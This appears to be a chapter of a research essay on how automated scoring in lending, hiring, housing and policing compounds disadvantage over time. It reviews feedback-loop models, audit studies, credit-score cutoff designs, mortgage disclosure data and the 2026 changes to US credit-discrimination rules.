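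### How a small difference compounds

Suppose lenders decide on loans once a year, and researchers compare the share of people with a good credit record in two groups. The gap is the difference between the two shares, and four numbers, invented for this example, determine how it changes.

| | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of this year's gap that would remain next year if lenders refused both groups equally often | 0.8 |
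| b | Good records lost for each extra refusal | 0.5 |
| c | Extra refusals for each point of the gap in records | 0.2 |
| d | Extra refusals for people with the same record | 0.02 |

Next year's gap is what remains of this year's gap plus the damage from this year's unequal refusals:

gap(t+1) = a · gap(t) + b · (d + c · gap(t))

If the groups start out equal, lenders refuse the disadvantaged group 2 percentage points more often in the first year. Half of those refusals cost someone a good record, so the gap is 1 point. To find where it ends up, collect the terms:

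gap(t+1) = (a + b·c) · gap(t) + b·d

The gap stops growing when next year's value equals this year's. Calling that value G gives G = (a + b·c) · G + b·d, and therefore:

G = b·d / (1 − a − b·c)

With these numbers, G = 0.01 / (1 − 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.10, or 10 points. If worse records did not lead to more refusals (c = 0), G would be 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 points. The table shows the path to each value.

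| Year | Gap with feedback (points) | Gap without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Long run | 10.0 | 5.0 |

After five years the two paths are only 0.7 points apart, so it would be hard to tell from a five-year study whether feedback was occurring, even though feedback eventually doubles the harm.

The formula works only if a + b·c is below 1. At 1 or above, the gap keeps growing until it reaches some limit that the formula leaves out. When the sum is just below 1, small changes in a, b or c have a large effect on the result. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.85 doubles the long-run gap to 20 points, and a would be hard to estimate that precisely for real borrowers. The formula helps explain how a small difference grows, but a forecast based on it would be unreliable.

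### What an audit of one decision misses

Once the gap reaches 10 points, lenders refuse the disadvantaged group 4 points more often. Two of those points come from d, the different treatment of people with the same record. The other two come from the group's worse records (0.2 × 10). An auditor who compared only people with the same record would find a 2-point difference every year and miss the rest.

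Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) formally define these two parts in *Systemic Discrimination*. Direct discrimination is the effect of group membership itself on a decision, holding everything else about the person fixed. Systemic discrimination is the disparity that arises because direct discrimination in other decisions has already changed something relevant, such as work experience. Total discrimination is the sum of the two. An earlier version of the study (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates the difference with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike, but Black workers had faced discrimination in education, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job.

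The economists ran what they call an iterated audit, which tests for discrimination at successive decisions and estimates how earlier ones affect later ones. They sent fictitious applications to real vacancies at car-industry firms, using names that suggested the applicant was Black or white. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback. The difference was 4 points among applicants with one previous job. A previous job raised the chance of a callback by about 10 points overall, so being passed over for a first job also hurt an applicant's chances of getting a second.

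About half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, so an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have found only about half of the total. The callbacks are field evidence, but the link between the two rounds is a calculation, because the applicants were fictitious and nobody could follow them from one job to the next. The team used counts of local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers to estimate how many would have gained experience. They chose car firms because an earlier experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters had found the most direct discrimination there, so the 13 points are probably not typical of American employers.

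In a second experiment, the economists had a language model write recommendation letters for identical résumés with male or female names, and the wording of the letters differed noticeably. Real hiring managers then assigned a 21 percent higher wage to candidates with male names and letters written for men than to candidates with female names and letters written for women. When the letters were the same, the wage difference shrank and was no longer significant. The managers were rating invented candidates, but the experiment shows how software can pass on a disadvantage through people who don't treat the two groups differently themselves.

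Telling decision-makers about earlier discrimination may not be enough to offset it. In the 2022 version, hiring managers who learned that Black applicants had been less likely to get entry-level jobs still gave lower ratings to résumés with the thinner work histories that resulted.

### Refused everywhere

Compounding can happen even if every lender or landlord decides separately, but shared scores also concentrate refusals on the same people. Suppose three landlords each refuse 20 percent of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three will refuse about 8 people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent). If they use the same score and cutoff, all three will refuse the same 200.

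Each landlord's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so checking landlords one at a time would not reveal the difference. Now suppose landlords judge one group on references and interviews, with results that are independent from one landlord to the next, and judge another group, who have fewer references, entirely on the shared score. Each landlord refuses 20 percent of each group and appears even-handed, yet the second group is 25 times as likely to be refused everywhere. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) gives a related theoretical result, that inequality between groups can increase when decision-makers' rankings agree more closely for one group than for another.

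The best measurements of shared refusals come from the company pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Applicants played 12 to 16 games, and pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any other position the person applied to within 330 days. On average, its models recommended against 42 percent of applications. An employer with thousands of applicants would probably not consider the applications the models recommended against, although the study has no data on final hiring decisions.

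Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4 percent received none. If each position had independently turned down 42 percent of its applicants, the figures would be about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. This comparison is rough because positions varied in how selective they were, but the study's own calculation accounts for this and still finds significantly more people refused everywhere than independence predicts.

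Only part of the overlap came from employers using an identical model. Although 42 models screened applicants for more than one employer, few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Most of the overlap arose because different models used the same stored game results. Switching to a different model may therefore do little for applicants if its inputs are the same. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed the more general component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same data or models will tend to refuse the same people. Switching vendors may not help much either if the vendors use similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links similarity between models to a shared developer, shared architecture and similar size.

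### How much of the overlap comes from the software?

Some people would be refused often even if every employer used its own methods, because some applicants are less suitable. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the overlap in refusals is deserved.

The comparison data were the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But this is a weak benchmark, because the résumés were designed to be equally appealing and the firms had little reason to agree about who was worse. Real applicants differ, so even employers who never shared software would agree about some of them.

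*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any estimate of excess agreement depends on what the analyst assumes independence would look like and which models and cases they include, and that under some choices the excess can almost disappear. The finding that pymetrics never recommended 4 percent of ten-time applicants is solid, but it is uncertain how much of that 4 percent was caused by having a single vendor.

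The researchers also had pymetrics rescore a random sample of 1,000 applicants on 495 models, to see what would have happened if they had applied more widely. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the models. But applicants who applied to plausible positions would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being refused everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. These results are simulated, although they come from the company's real models and real people's data. The rescoring worked for only 939 of the 1,000 because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years, and the oldest of these records were from late 2018. Rerunning the software decades later would be much harder.

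Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether shared algorithms are bad in themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether they raise the risk of excluding people from everything, and considers the loss of information a stronger objection. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show in a mathematical model that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. A good candidate overlooked by one firm may be hired by another that uses a different method, but if every firm uses the same method, nobody hires the candidate or discovers the mistake.

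For people seeking housing, the total number of refusals matters less than how they are distributed. In the example of the three landlords, 1,000 applicants receive 600 refusals on average whether the landlords share a score or use separate ones. Someone refused by one landlord can rent from another, but someone refused by all three may end up homeless. I think this is a good reason to worry about shared scores in housing and credit, even if they make no more mistakes than separate ones.

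### When everyone gets scored

Universal use also makes harm harder to measure. If every landlord in a country uses the same score, researchers have no comparison group like Raleigh and the other cities that the HOLC left unmapped.

The effect of a refusal depends on how many other landlords use the same score, which makes the score hard to study while it spreads. When the three landlords decide independently, someone refused by the first has a 96 percent chance that at least one of the other two will accept them. A researcher who followed those people would correctly conclude that a refusal did little damage. Once all three use the score, someone refused by the first has no chance with the other two. An accurate estimate from the early years can therefore be far too low a decade later.

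Researchers can still compare people just above and just below a cutoff, who differ very little except in the decision they received. This can give a reliable estimate of how much a refusal harms someone when everyone uses the score. It can't show what would have happened if the score had never existed, because people above the cutoff are in the same market. Some of them may have got a flat only because the score kept someone else out, so the measured gap could be larger than the total loss, as at the HOLC lines.

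### Patrols and the records they create

The feedback in the compounding formula works through the person, whose record gets worse after a refusal. Feedback can also work through the data used to train the model. When a patrol forecast is based on past arrests, police are sent to places with many arrests. They make more arrests there, and the next forecast uses those arrests as evidence.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn to model predictive policing in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer covers two areas. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

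If the areas have the same crime rate, the officer's time should be split equally, but the model's long-run split depends on the balls it started with and on early luck. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If area A has a crime rate of 10 percent and area B 11 percent, the officer eventually goes only to B.

The shift in patrols can take a very long time. On the model's average path, starting from equal records, the number of recorded crimes in area B would have to grow about 86-fold before area A's share of patrols fell to 40 percent. Larger differences in crime rates and early flukes speed this up, but researchers could easily miss a loop like this in a study lasting a year or two.

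Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. The table shows the long-run share of patrols in area A, calculated from Ensign and colleagues' formula. Based on the crime rates, area A's fair share is 10/21, or 48 percent.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data (percent) | Patrols in area A (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 |
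| 10 | 38 |
| 50 | 46 |
| 100 | 48 |

In this model, a modest number of reports removes most of the distortion. The model assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally often, which is unlikely in practice. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation based on Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

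One simulation used crime records from Baltimore to compare forecasting software with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to find places with a lot of recorded crime. Over the 300 simulated days, the software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer period. In some versions the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. In an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac, which used drug arrests in Oakland, the software kept sending police to Black communities. Which neighbourhoods a feedback loop harms seems to depend heavily on the city and on which records the software uses.

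The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map with twenty small boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether software or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days. The software's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also about twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

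This is good evidence against a large immediate bias, but the trial could hardly have detected one that builds up. The software and the analyst worked on randomly assigned days in the same division, so crimes recorded on either kind of day entered the history available on later days. If the software had gradually distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day. The software also used reported burglaries and car crime, which should produce a weaker feedback loop than drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if a system uses arrests or crimes where officers have more discretion.

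To detect a slow feedback loop, a trial would have to assign whole police divisions to either the software or analysts for several years and keep their data separate. It would also have to send a few patrols at random, so that researchers could compare the records with what officers find elsewhere. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes a less demanding remedy, which filters the incoming data from each place by the probability that the forecast would send a patrol there. This works only if the police keep those probabilities.

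Loan and bail decisions have a related problem, known as selective labels. Nobody sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid or a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

### Models of long-term fairness

Computer scientists have built models to study whether decisions that look fair today remain fair after many rounds. Almost all of this work is mathematics and simulation. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) models a population in which each person has a level of qualification, such as creditworthiness, that can rise or fall after each decision. It measures fairness by whether two groups can expect the same total gain over time.

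The modellers split any difference into three parts. For a lender, the direct effect is what the loan itself does for the borrower. The delayed effect works through the borrower's changed circumstances, for example when a better credit record leads to another loan. The spurious effect is the difference that the environment would produce even if the lender refused everybody, and it resembles the pre-trend in the redlining studies. The modellers can calculate it exactly, because they wrote the rules of their model, whereas Aaronson and colleagues had to infer it from old censuses.

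Lear and Zhang also summarise earlier models, including one by Hu and Chen from 2018 in which unequal access to resources leads two groups to invest differently in their skills, reinforcing the original inequality. There is some laboratory evidence for this. In the 2022 version of their study, Bohren and colleagues told participants that one of two companies would pay their group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this put in less effort, and so earned less from the other company too, although it treated everyone equally.

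Another 2018 model, of lending by Liu and colleagues, suggests that common fairness rules, such as approving both groups at the same rate, generally don't improve the disadvantaged group's position over time. The compounding formula shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the gap in credit records has reached 10 points. If lenders start treating people with the same record equally (d = 0) but still use the records, the gap shrinks by a tenth each year, leaving 3.5 points after ten years. If they instead refuse both groups equally often, it shrinks by a fifth each year, leaving 1.1 points.

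The formula counts only the harm done by refusals, which makes the second policy look clearly better. A loan that a borrower can't repay also damages their credit record, and lenders who approve more people with poor records will make more of those loans. Whether the second policy closes the gap faster or widens it depends on how many of the additional borrowers repay, which a simulation has to assume.

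## Lending: score cutoffs, adoption dates and mortgage records

Some people whose loan applications American lenders first assessed with automated systems have since retired. The company Fair, Isaac introduced the general-purpose credit score now called FICO in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released underwriting software called Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector. Lenders entered an application and learned whether Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy the loan.

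Freddie Mac tested its automated underwriting software on about a thousand loans that lenders had already made to lower-income buyers. Its underwriters had reviewed the same loans, so the company could see who repaid even among borrowers they would have refused. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) reports that the underwriters would have approved about half of these loans, while a later version of the software approved nearly nine in ten and predicted default more accurately. The software also approved many more of the minority borrowers. Freddie Mac employees co-wrote the paper, and the sample did not include people whom lenders had turned away at the start.

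*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) gives one reason for the extra approvals. Human underwriters had strictly limited debt payments relative to income. In the statistical models, this ratio added little to the prediction of default, so the software let people borrow more against the same income. Young college graduates, who could expect their incomes to rise, benefited most.

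For a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve matched about 300,000 credit files to Social Security records of race. On a scale where the average person scores about 50, the mean was about 26 for Black people and 54 for white people. A lender who ranked applicants by score would therefore have refused Black applicants much more often, without knowing anyone's race. The scores predicted default within each group, and Black borrowers on average defaulted somewhat more often than their scores implied.

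These studies measured approvals and repayment within a few years of a loan. To learn how a refusal in 1996 affected someone's wealth by 2026, researchers need to compare approved and refused applicants who were nearly identical in 1996.

### The 620 rule

A score cutoff design compares people just above and just below a score at which a decision changes. The best-known cutoff in American lending is a FICO score of 620. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* reports that in the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published research showing that about half of all defaults came from borrowers below 620, and told lenders to take extra care with applicants below that score. Someone with 619 is almost exactly as risky as someone with 620, but lenders could treat them very differently.

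The effect of crossing the line is the jump in the average outcome at that score:

jump = (average outcome just above 620) − (average outcome just below 620)

Researchers usually fit one line or curve to the people below the 620 cutoff and another to the people above it, then measure the gap between the two at the cutoff. This is a boundary design that uses a score instead of a street as the boundary. It requires everything else about the borrowers to change smoothly at the cutoff, but it doesn't require parallel trends.

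Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the credit score cutoff of 620 to study the subprime mortgage boom. Lenders were selling most of these loans to be securitized, meaning pooled and resold to investors. They argued that because investors bought loans at 620 and above more readily, lenders had less reason to check those borrowers. Loans just above 620 should therefore default more often than loans just below, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores.

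They found that, among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, and the loans just above defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often. They concluded that the ease of selling loans had weakened lenders' screening.

### Who made the rule?

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept the jump in defaults but dispute its cause. They trace the cutoff to the underwriting guidelines for lenders rather than to investors' buying habits. A thorough check costs about the same for any applicant but is more useful for riskier ones, so a lender might sensibly do it only for applicants below 620. The check screens out some bad risks, leaving fewer and safer loans just below the line. This explanation predicts the same two jumps as the first one, even if lenders never sell a loan.

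The two explanations differ on whether a loan's chance of being sold also jumps at 620. Bubb and Kaufman found cases where lenders' screening changed at the cutoff but the chance of sale did not jump. In follow-up work, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) report similar jumps among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, among loans too large for those companies to buy, and among loans from 2008 and 2009, when the private market for subprime securities had collapsed.

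Keys and his co-authors objected that Bubb and Kaufman had pooled loans sold to private investors with those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the private investors' rule applied only to low-documentation loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig found that securitization did affect screening in the low-documentation part of the subprime market, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

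Bubb and Kaufman explain the rule's origin better, because lenders kept using it after the investors were gone. Investors may still have had some additional effect on low-documentation loans. The dispute resembles the one over the HOLC and the FHA, in which either agency could have caused a real difference at a boundary. The rule's origin matters less for a study of slow harm, where the question is how being refused affects a person, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to restrict securitization.

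### What the cutoff could show decades later

Suppose researchers could identify everyone who applied for a mortgage in 1999 with a credit score near 620 and find out which of them owned a home in 2026. The percentages below are invented.

| | Just below 620 | Just above 620 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in 1999 | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Owns a home in 2026 | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The cutoff changed the decision for only 20 of every 100 applicants, so the two-point jump in ownership must come from them. Dividing 2 by 20 gives 0.10, which means that an approval in 1999 made these applicants 10 percentage points more likely to own a home 27 years later. The same calculation would work for wealth if tax or estate records included it.

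The estimate applies only to applicants whose approval depended on the cutoff. It doesn't cover people with scores of 520, whom nearly every lender refused and who may have suffered most. It also measures the effect of a single refusal, and many people improve their score and try again.

Nobody seems to have followed borrowers from a score cutoff for anything close to 27 years. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2022) uses the higher minimum scores that lenders set after the financial crisis to follow people in a large panel of credit records over a shorter period. The new thresholds cut borrowing sharply at first. The effect faded as people found other ways to borrow, but it was still sizeable four years later, and it was concentrated among younger adults. Four years is too short to tell whether those people bought homes later at a higher price or never bought.

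Such a study can fail if applicants or lenders manipulate the score. A loan officer who sees a score of 617, just below a cutoff of 620, can tell the customer to pay down a credit card and come back in a month. If organised customers are more likely to do this, the group just above 620 will contain more of them, and they would probably have done better with or without the loan. The usual check is to count applicants at each score and look for a pile-up just above the cutoff. This requires a file of applications, because in a file of approved loans, such as the one Keys and colleagues used, the count jumps at any cutoff that affects approval, whether or not anyone manipulated the score.

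Lenders also use different thresholds. If only a third of them enforced 620, and the rest set their minimum at 580 or 640, the jump in approvals at 620 in the example would shrink from 20 points to about 7, and the jump in ownership from 2 points to 0.7. Dividing the ownership jump by the approval jump would still give 10 points, but a jump of 0.7 is hard to distinguish from random variation. A researcher who doesn't know the thresholds can look for them in the data, but may mistake random variation for a threshold.

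A third difficulty is that a score of 620 may also bring a lower interest rate or a smaller down payment. Some of the two-point jump would then come from the better terms, and the division would overstate the effect of approval.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae removed its minimum credit score of 620 for loans submitted through Desktop Underwriter. If that rule caused the jumps at 620, they should shrink among later applicants. If they persist, lenders are enforcing minimums of their own.

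### Studying software by the date it arrived

Many systems have no known cutoff, or one that nobody outside the company can see. Researchers can still compare how a lender's decisions changed after it adopted the system with how decisions changed over the same period at similar lenders that had not adopted it. This is a difference-in-differences design based on adoption dates.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided more than $800 billion to American small businesses during the pandemic. The program's design rules out most of the usual explanations for a racial disparity in lending. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so banks faced no credit risk, and a firm's payroll determined the size of its loan. But banks received far more applications than they could process,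 and chose which firms to serve first.

Some smaller banks outsourced their back-office processing to a software company partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses, 4.4 percent beforehand, rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not. Part of the rise came about because the software made it worthwhile to process small loans and serve firms in other places. With detailed controls for loan size, location and similar characteristics, the effect was still 4.3 points, nearly doubling the original share. The effect was larger in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, based on measures including racist Google searches and housing segregation.

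The banks chose to automate, and a bank might have done so to reach new customers. A second test in the same study avoids this problem because the online marketplace Lendio had sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders more or less at random, and applicants had no say in where theirs went. At financial technology companies, the most automated lenders, Howell and colleagues found no racial gap in the chance of a loan. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one. They were also 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from any lender when Lendio had sent their application to a conventional lender.

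This is strong evidence that automation can reduce discrimination, and a warning against assuming that software caused every harm in the record. But the study covers automated paperwork, such as payroll checks, not automated predictions of who will repay. The owners' races are predicted from names and locations, for 4.2 million of the 11.8 million loans. The study also does not follow firms after the loan decision. Finding out whether the refused firms closed, or their owners lost their homes, would require the kind of linkage that Aaronson and colleagues had for the children of the graded streets.

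Lenders' own files leave out what happens to the customers they stop serving. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated scoring, and estimated that scoring raised profits by roughly a thousand dollars a loan. The company had good reason to record its earnings on each loan, but no reason to track the customers it no longer served.

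### When the comparison group adopts too

Estimates based on adoption dates can be wrong, especially when the harm grows over time. Suppose lenders in county A adopt a scoring system at the start of 2000 and lenders in county B adopt it at the start of 2005. The system lowers home ownership by one percentage point for every year of use, and nothing else changes.

| | End of 2004 | End of 2006 | Change |
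|---|---|---|---|
| County A (adopted 2000) | −5 | −7 | −2 |
| County B (adopted 2005) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A researcher estimating the system's effect on county B might use county A as the comparison group, since nothing new happened there in 2005. The estimate is −2 − (−2) = 0, so the system looks harmless, but only because county A was still being harmed by its own earlier adoption. If the damage sped up over time, the estimate would be positive and the system would appear to help. A standard regression on many counties with different adoption dates automatically includes some of these comparisons in its average.

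Econometricians now avoid this error by comparing adopters only with places that have not yet adopted. In the example, this gives the correct answer of −5 for county A, but only up to the end of 2004, because no county is left for comparison from 2005. This design can measure harm over a period no longer than the gap between the first and last adoptions.

For mortgage software that gap was short. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released their systems in the same year and bought loans all over the country, and most lenders that sold to them had switched within several years. The cleanest comparisons therefore cover only a few years, but researchers could still use linked records to track later differences between people who applied during that period. A family refused in 1996 by a lender that had not yet switched can still be compared in 2026 with a similar family approved by one that had, if the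 families differed only in when their lenders switched.

### When a mark disappears from the file

A third kind of date is the one on which information leaves a credit report. American credit bureaus remove a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which people repay part of their debts under a plan, after seven years. They remove a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court cancels most debts, after ten. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared the two groups as the seventh year passed. The Chapter 13 filers had done nothing new on the day their records were removed, so a sudden change must come from the removal.

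Credit scores rose sharply when the bankruptcy mark disappeared, and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. The economists then linked bankruptcy files to tax records and found no effect on employment or earnings, with an estimate precise enough to rule out all but small effects. They suggest that employers, unlike lenders, have many other ways to judge an applicant.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found a different result in Sweden. Among people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, having the default on file for one more year lowered employment by about 3 percentage points. The Swedish borrowers were a very different group, poorer and less steadily employed, so any claim that a bad credit record harms people's careers has to specify which people it covers.

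Deleting a bankruptcy from credit records can slowly harm some borrowers by giving them more credit. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed Americans whose bankruptcies were deleted after ten years. Their scores and credit limits rose, but over the following years they defaulted more than their old scores had predicted, and their scores fell below the level they had been heading toward.

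Deleting default records may also harm people who never had one. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates that borrowing rose by 11.8 percent among people whom lenders now saw as safer, fell by 6.4 percent among those who now looked riskier because lenders could not tell them from defaulters, and fell by 3.5 percent overall. Using the second group as the comparison would have overstated the effect of deletion by adding that group's loss to the first group's gain.

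All these designs measure the effect of removing a mark that someone has carried for years. They can't measure the damage it did during those years, and in the American case the comparison lasts only three years, until the Chapter 7 records are removed too.

### How unequal are automated decisions today?

*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996), a Boston Fed study of applications from 1990, is the standard benchmark for racial gaps in mortgage approvals. It reports that lenders refused 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white ones. Differences in credit history, debt and other characteristics explained 10 points of that 18-point gap, leaving 8 unexplained.

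Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo repeated the exercise with national data from 2018 and 2019 in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Their confidential records included the credit score and the recommendation of the underwriting software, which does not use race. The unexplained gap in refusals was 1 to 2 percentage points. Some of this gap also came from risk factors missing from the data, such as incomplete paperwork, because the software's recommendations reflected differences that the other variables did not. Direct discrimination by lenders probably plays a much smaller role in refusals than it did in 1990, although a national sample is not perfectly comparable with a single city.

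Most of the total gap remains, however, because it comes from lower scores and higher debts. Bohren and colleagues draw this distinction between direct and systemic discrimination. Even the small part not explained by scores and debts may matter over time. In the invented compounding formula from the discussion of repeated scores, cutting the extra refusals for people with the same record from 2 points to 1.5 still leaves a long-run gap of 7.5 points.

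*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than equally risky white borrowers, even when a government-backed guarantee removed the lender's credit risk. The difference cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Financial technology lenders had similar gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Each borrower's share is a few dollars or tens of dollars a month, so the harm from a single decision is small and builds up slowly.

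More powerful models may help some groups more than others. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on American mortgages with a conventional regression and with a random forest, the method that Hynsjö and Perdoni used to grade unmapped cities. The forest was more accurate, and it lowered the predicted risk for about two-thirds of white and Asian borrowers but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market where lenders set rates by these predictions, the forest widened the gap in rates between the groups. This happened mostly because the forest was more flexible, not because it could guess race from other variables, so deleting the variables that reveal race would have changed little.

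Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, find that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their files hold less information, a problem no scoring model can fix alone. In their model of the mortgage market, equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approvals. This could easily become a loop, because a person refused credit builds no history, which leaves little data for the next score.

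Lenders can now also ask a language model for a decision. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models from three leading developers real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher for the same rate. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

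The experiment tested models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. It also stated the applicant's race, which a lender would normally leave out. For a long-run study, it matters more that adding one sentence to the instructions changed the outcome. Unless the lender archives the exact instructions with each decision, nobody in 2050 will be able to tell which applicants were assessed under which version.

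### What the mortgage records hold

Most of the American evidence on mortgages depends on data reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, or HMDA. At first lenders published only totals for each census tract. Since 1990 they have reported individual applications, including refusals, with the applicant's race, sex and income. They began reporting credit scores, interest rates and the use of underwriting software in 2018. The table shows where to find the main items.

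| Anyone can download | Only regulators and approved users see | Nobody collects |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason for refusal | Credit score | Name or Social Security number |
| Race, ethnicity, sex, income and age range | The software's recommendation | Version of the underwriting software |
| Census tract | Property address | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Interest rate and rounded loan amount | Exact dates of application and decision | People who were put off before applying |

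The public file has no scores, so no one can use it to run a score cutoff study. Someone with access to the confidential file could run one, but only for applications since 2018, so the first twenty-year results would come in 2038.

The missing names are a bigger obstacle. If the lender made the loan, researchers can use the address and date to find the mortgage, which names the borrower, in the county's land records. Fishback and colleagues found the 1930s borrowers in the same kind of books. Refused home buyers, the people most likely to have been harmed, are the hardest to trace because somebody else bought the house at the address in the file. Refused refinancing applicants are easier to trace, since they already own the house.

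Mortgage data also have gaps. In 2018 Congress let many smaller lenders leave out the newer items, according to CFPB's *Bureau Proposes Changes to HMDA Rules*. A CFPB rule exempts institutions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting any data in 2026. The number of reporting institutions fell from 4,908 for 2024 (Reg Report, *Census data, useful for HMDA and CRA compliance, released*, 2025) to 4,782 for 2025, according to FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators that publishes the data.

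Larger cuts may follow. The White House's executive order of 13 March 2026, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), directs the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to consider raising the asset threshold below which smaller banks are exempt from HMDA, excluding inquiries from its scope and strengthening privacy protections for the published data. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) described no such change among the mortgage items on the bureau's July agenda, but the agenda's preamble suggests it was current as of January, two months before the order. A higher threshold would remove small banks from the data, and they are a useful comparison group because they were the least automated lenders in the study by Howell and colleagues.

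### The change in credit-discrimination law

Until 2026, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test". A lender could break the law with a policy that treated everyone alike if the policy harmed one group much more and the lender could not justify it. This legal theory, called disparate impact, is the closest to what long-run studies find because it does not require proof of intent.

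On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and declared, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements showing an intent to discriminate. It also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes aimed at underserved borrowers. The final text hardly differs from the November 2025 proposal, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

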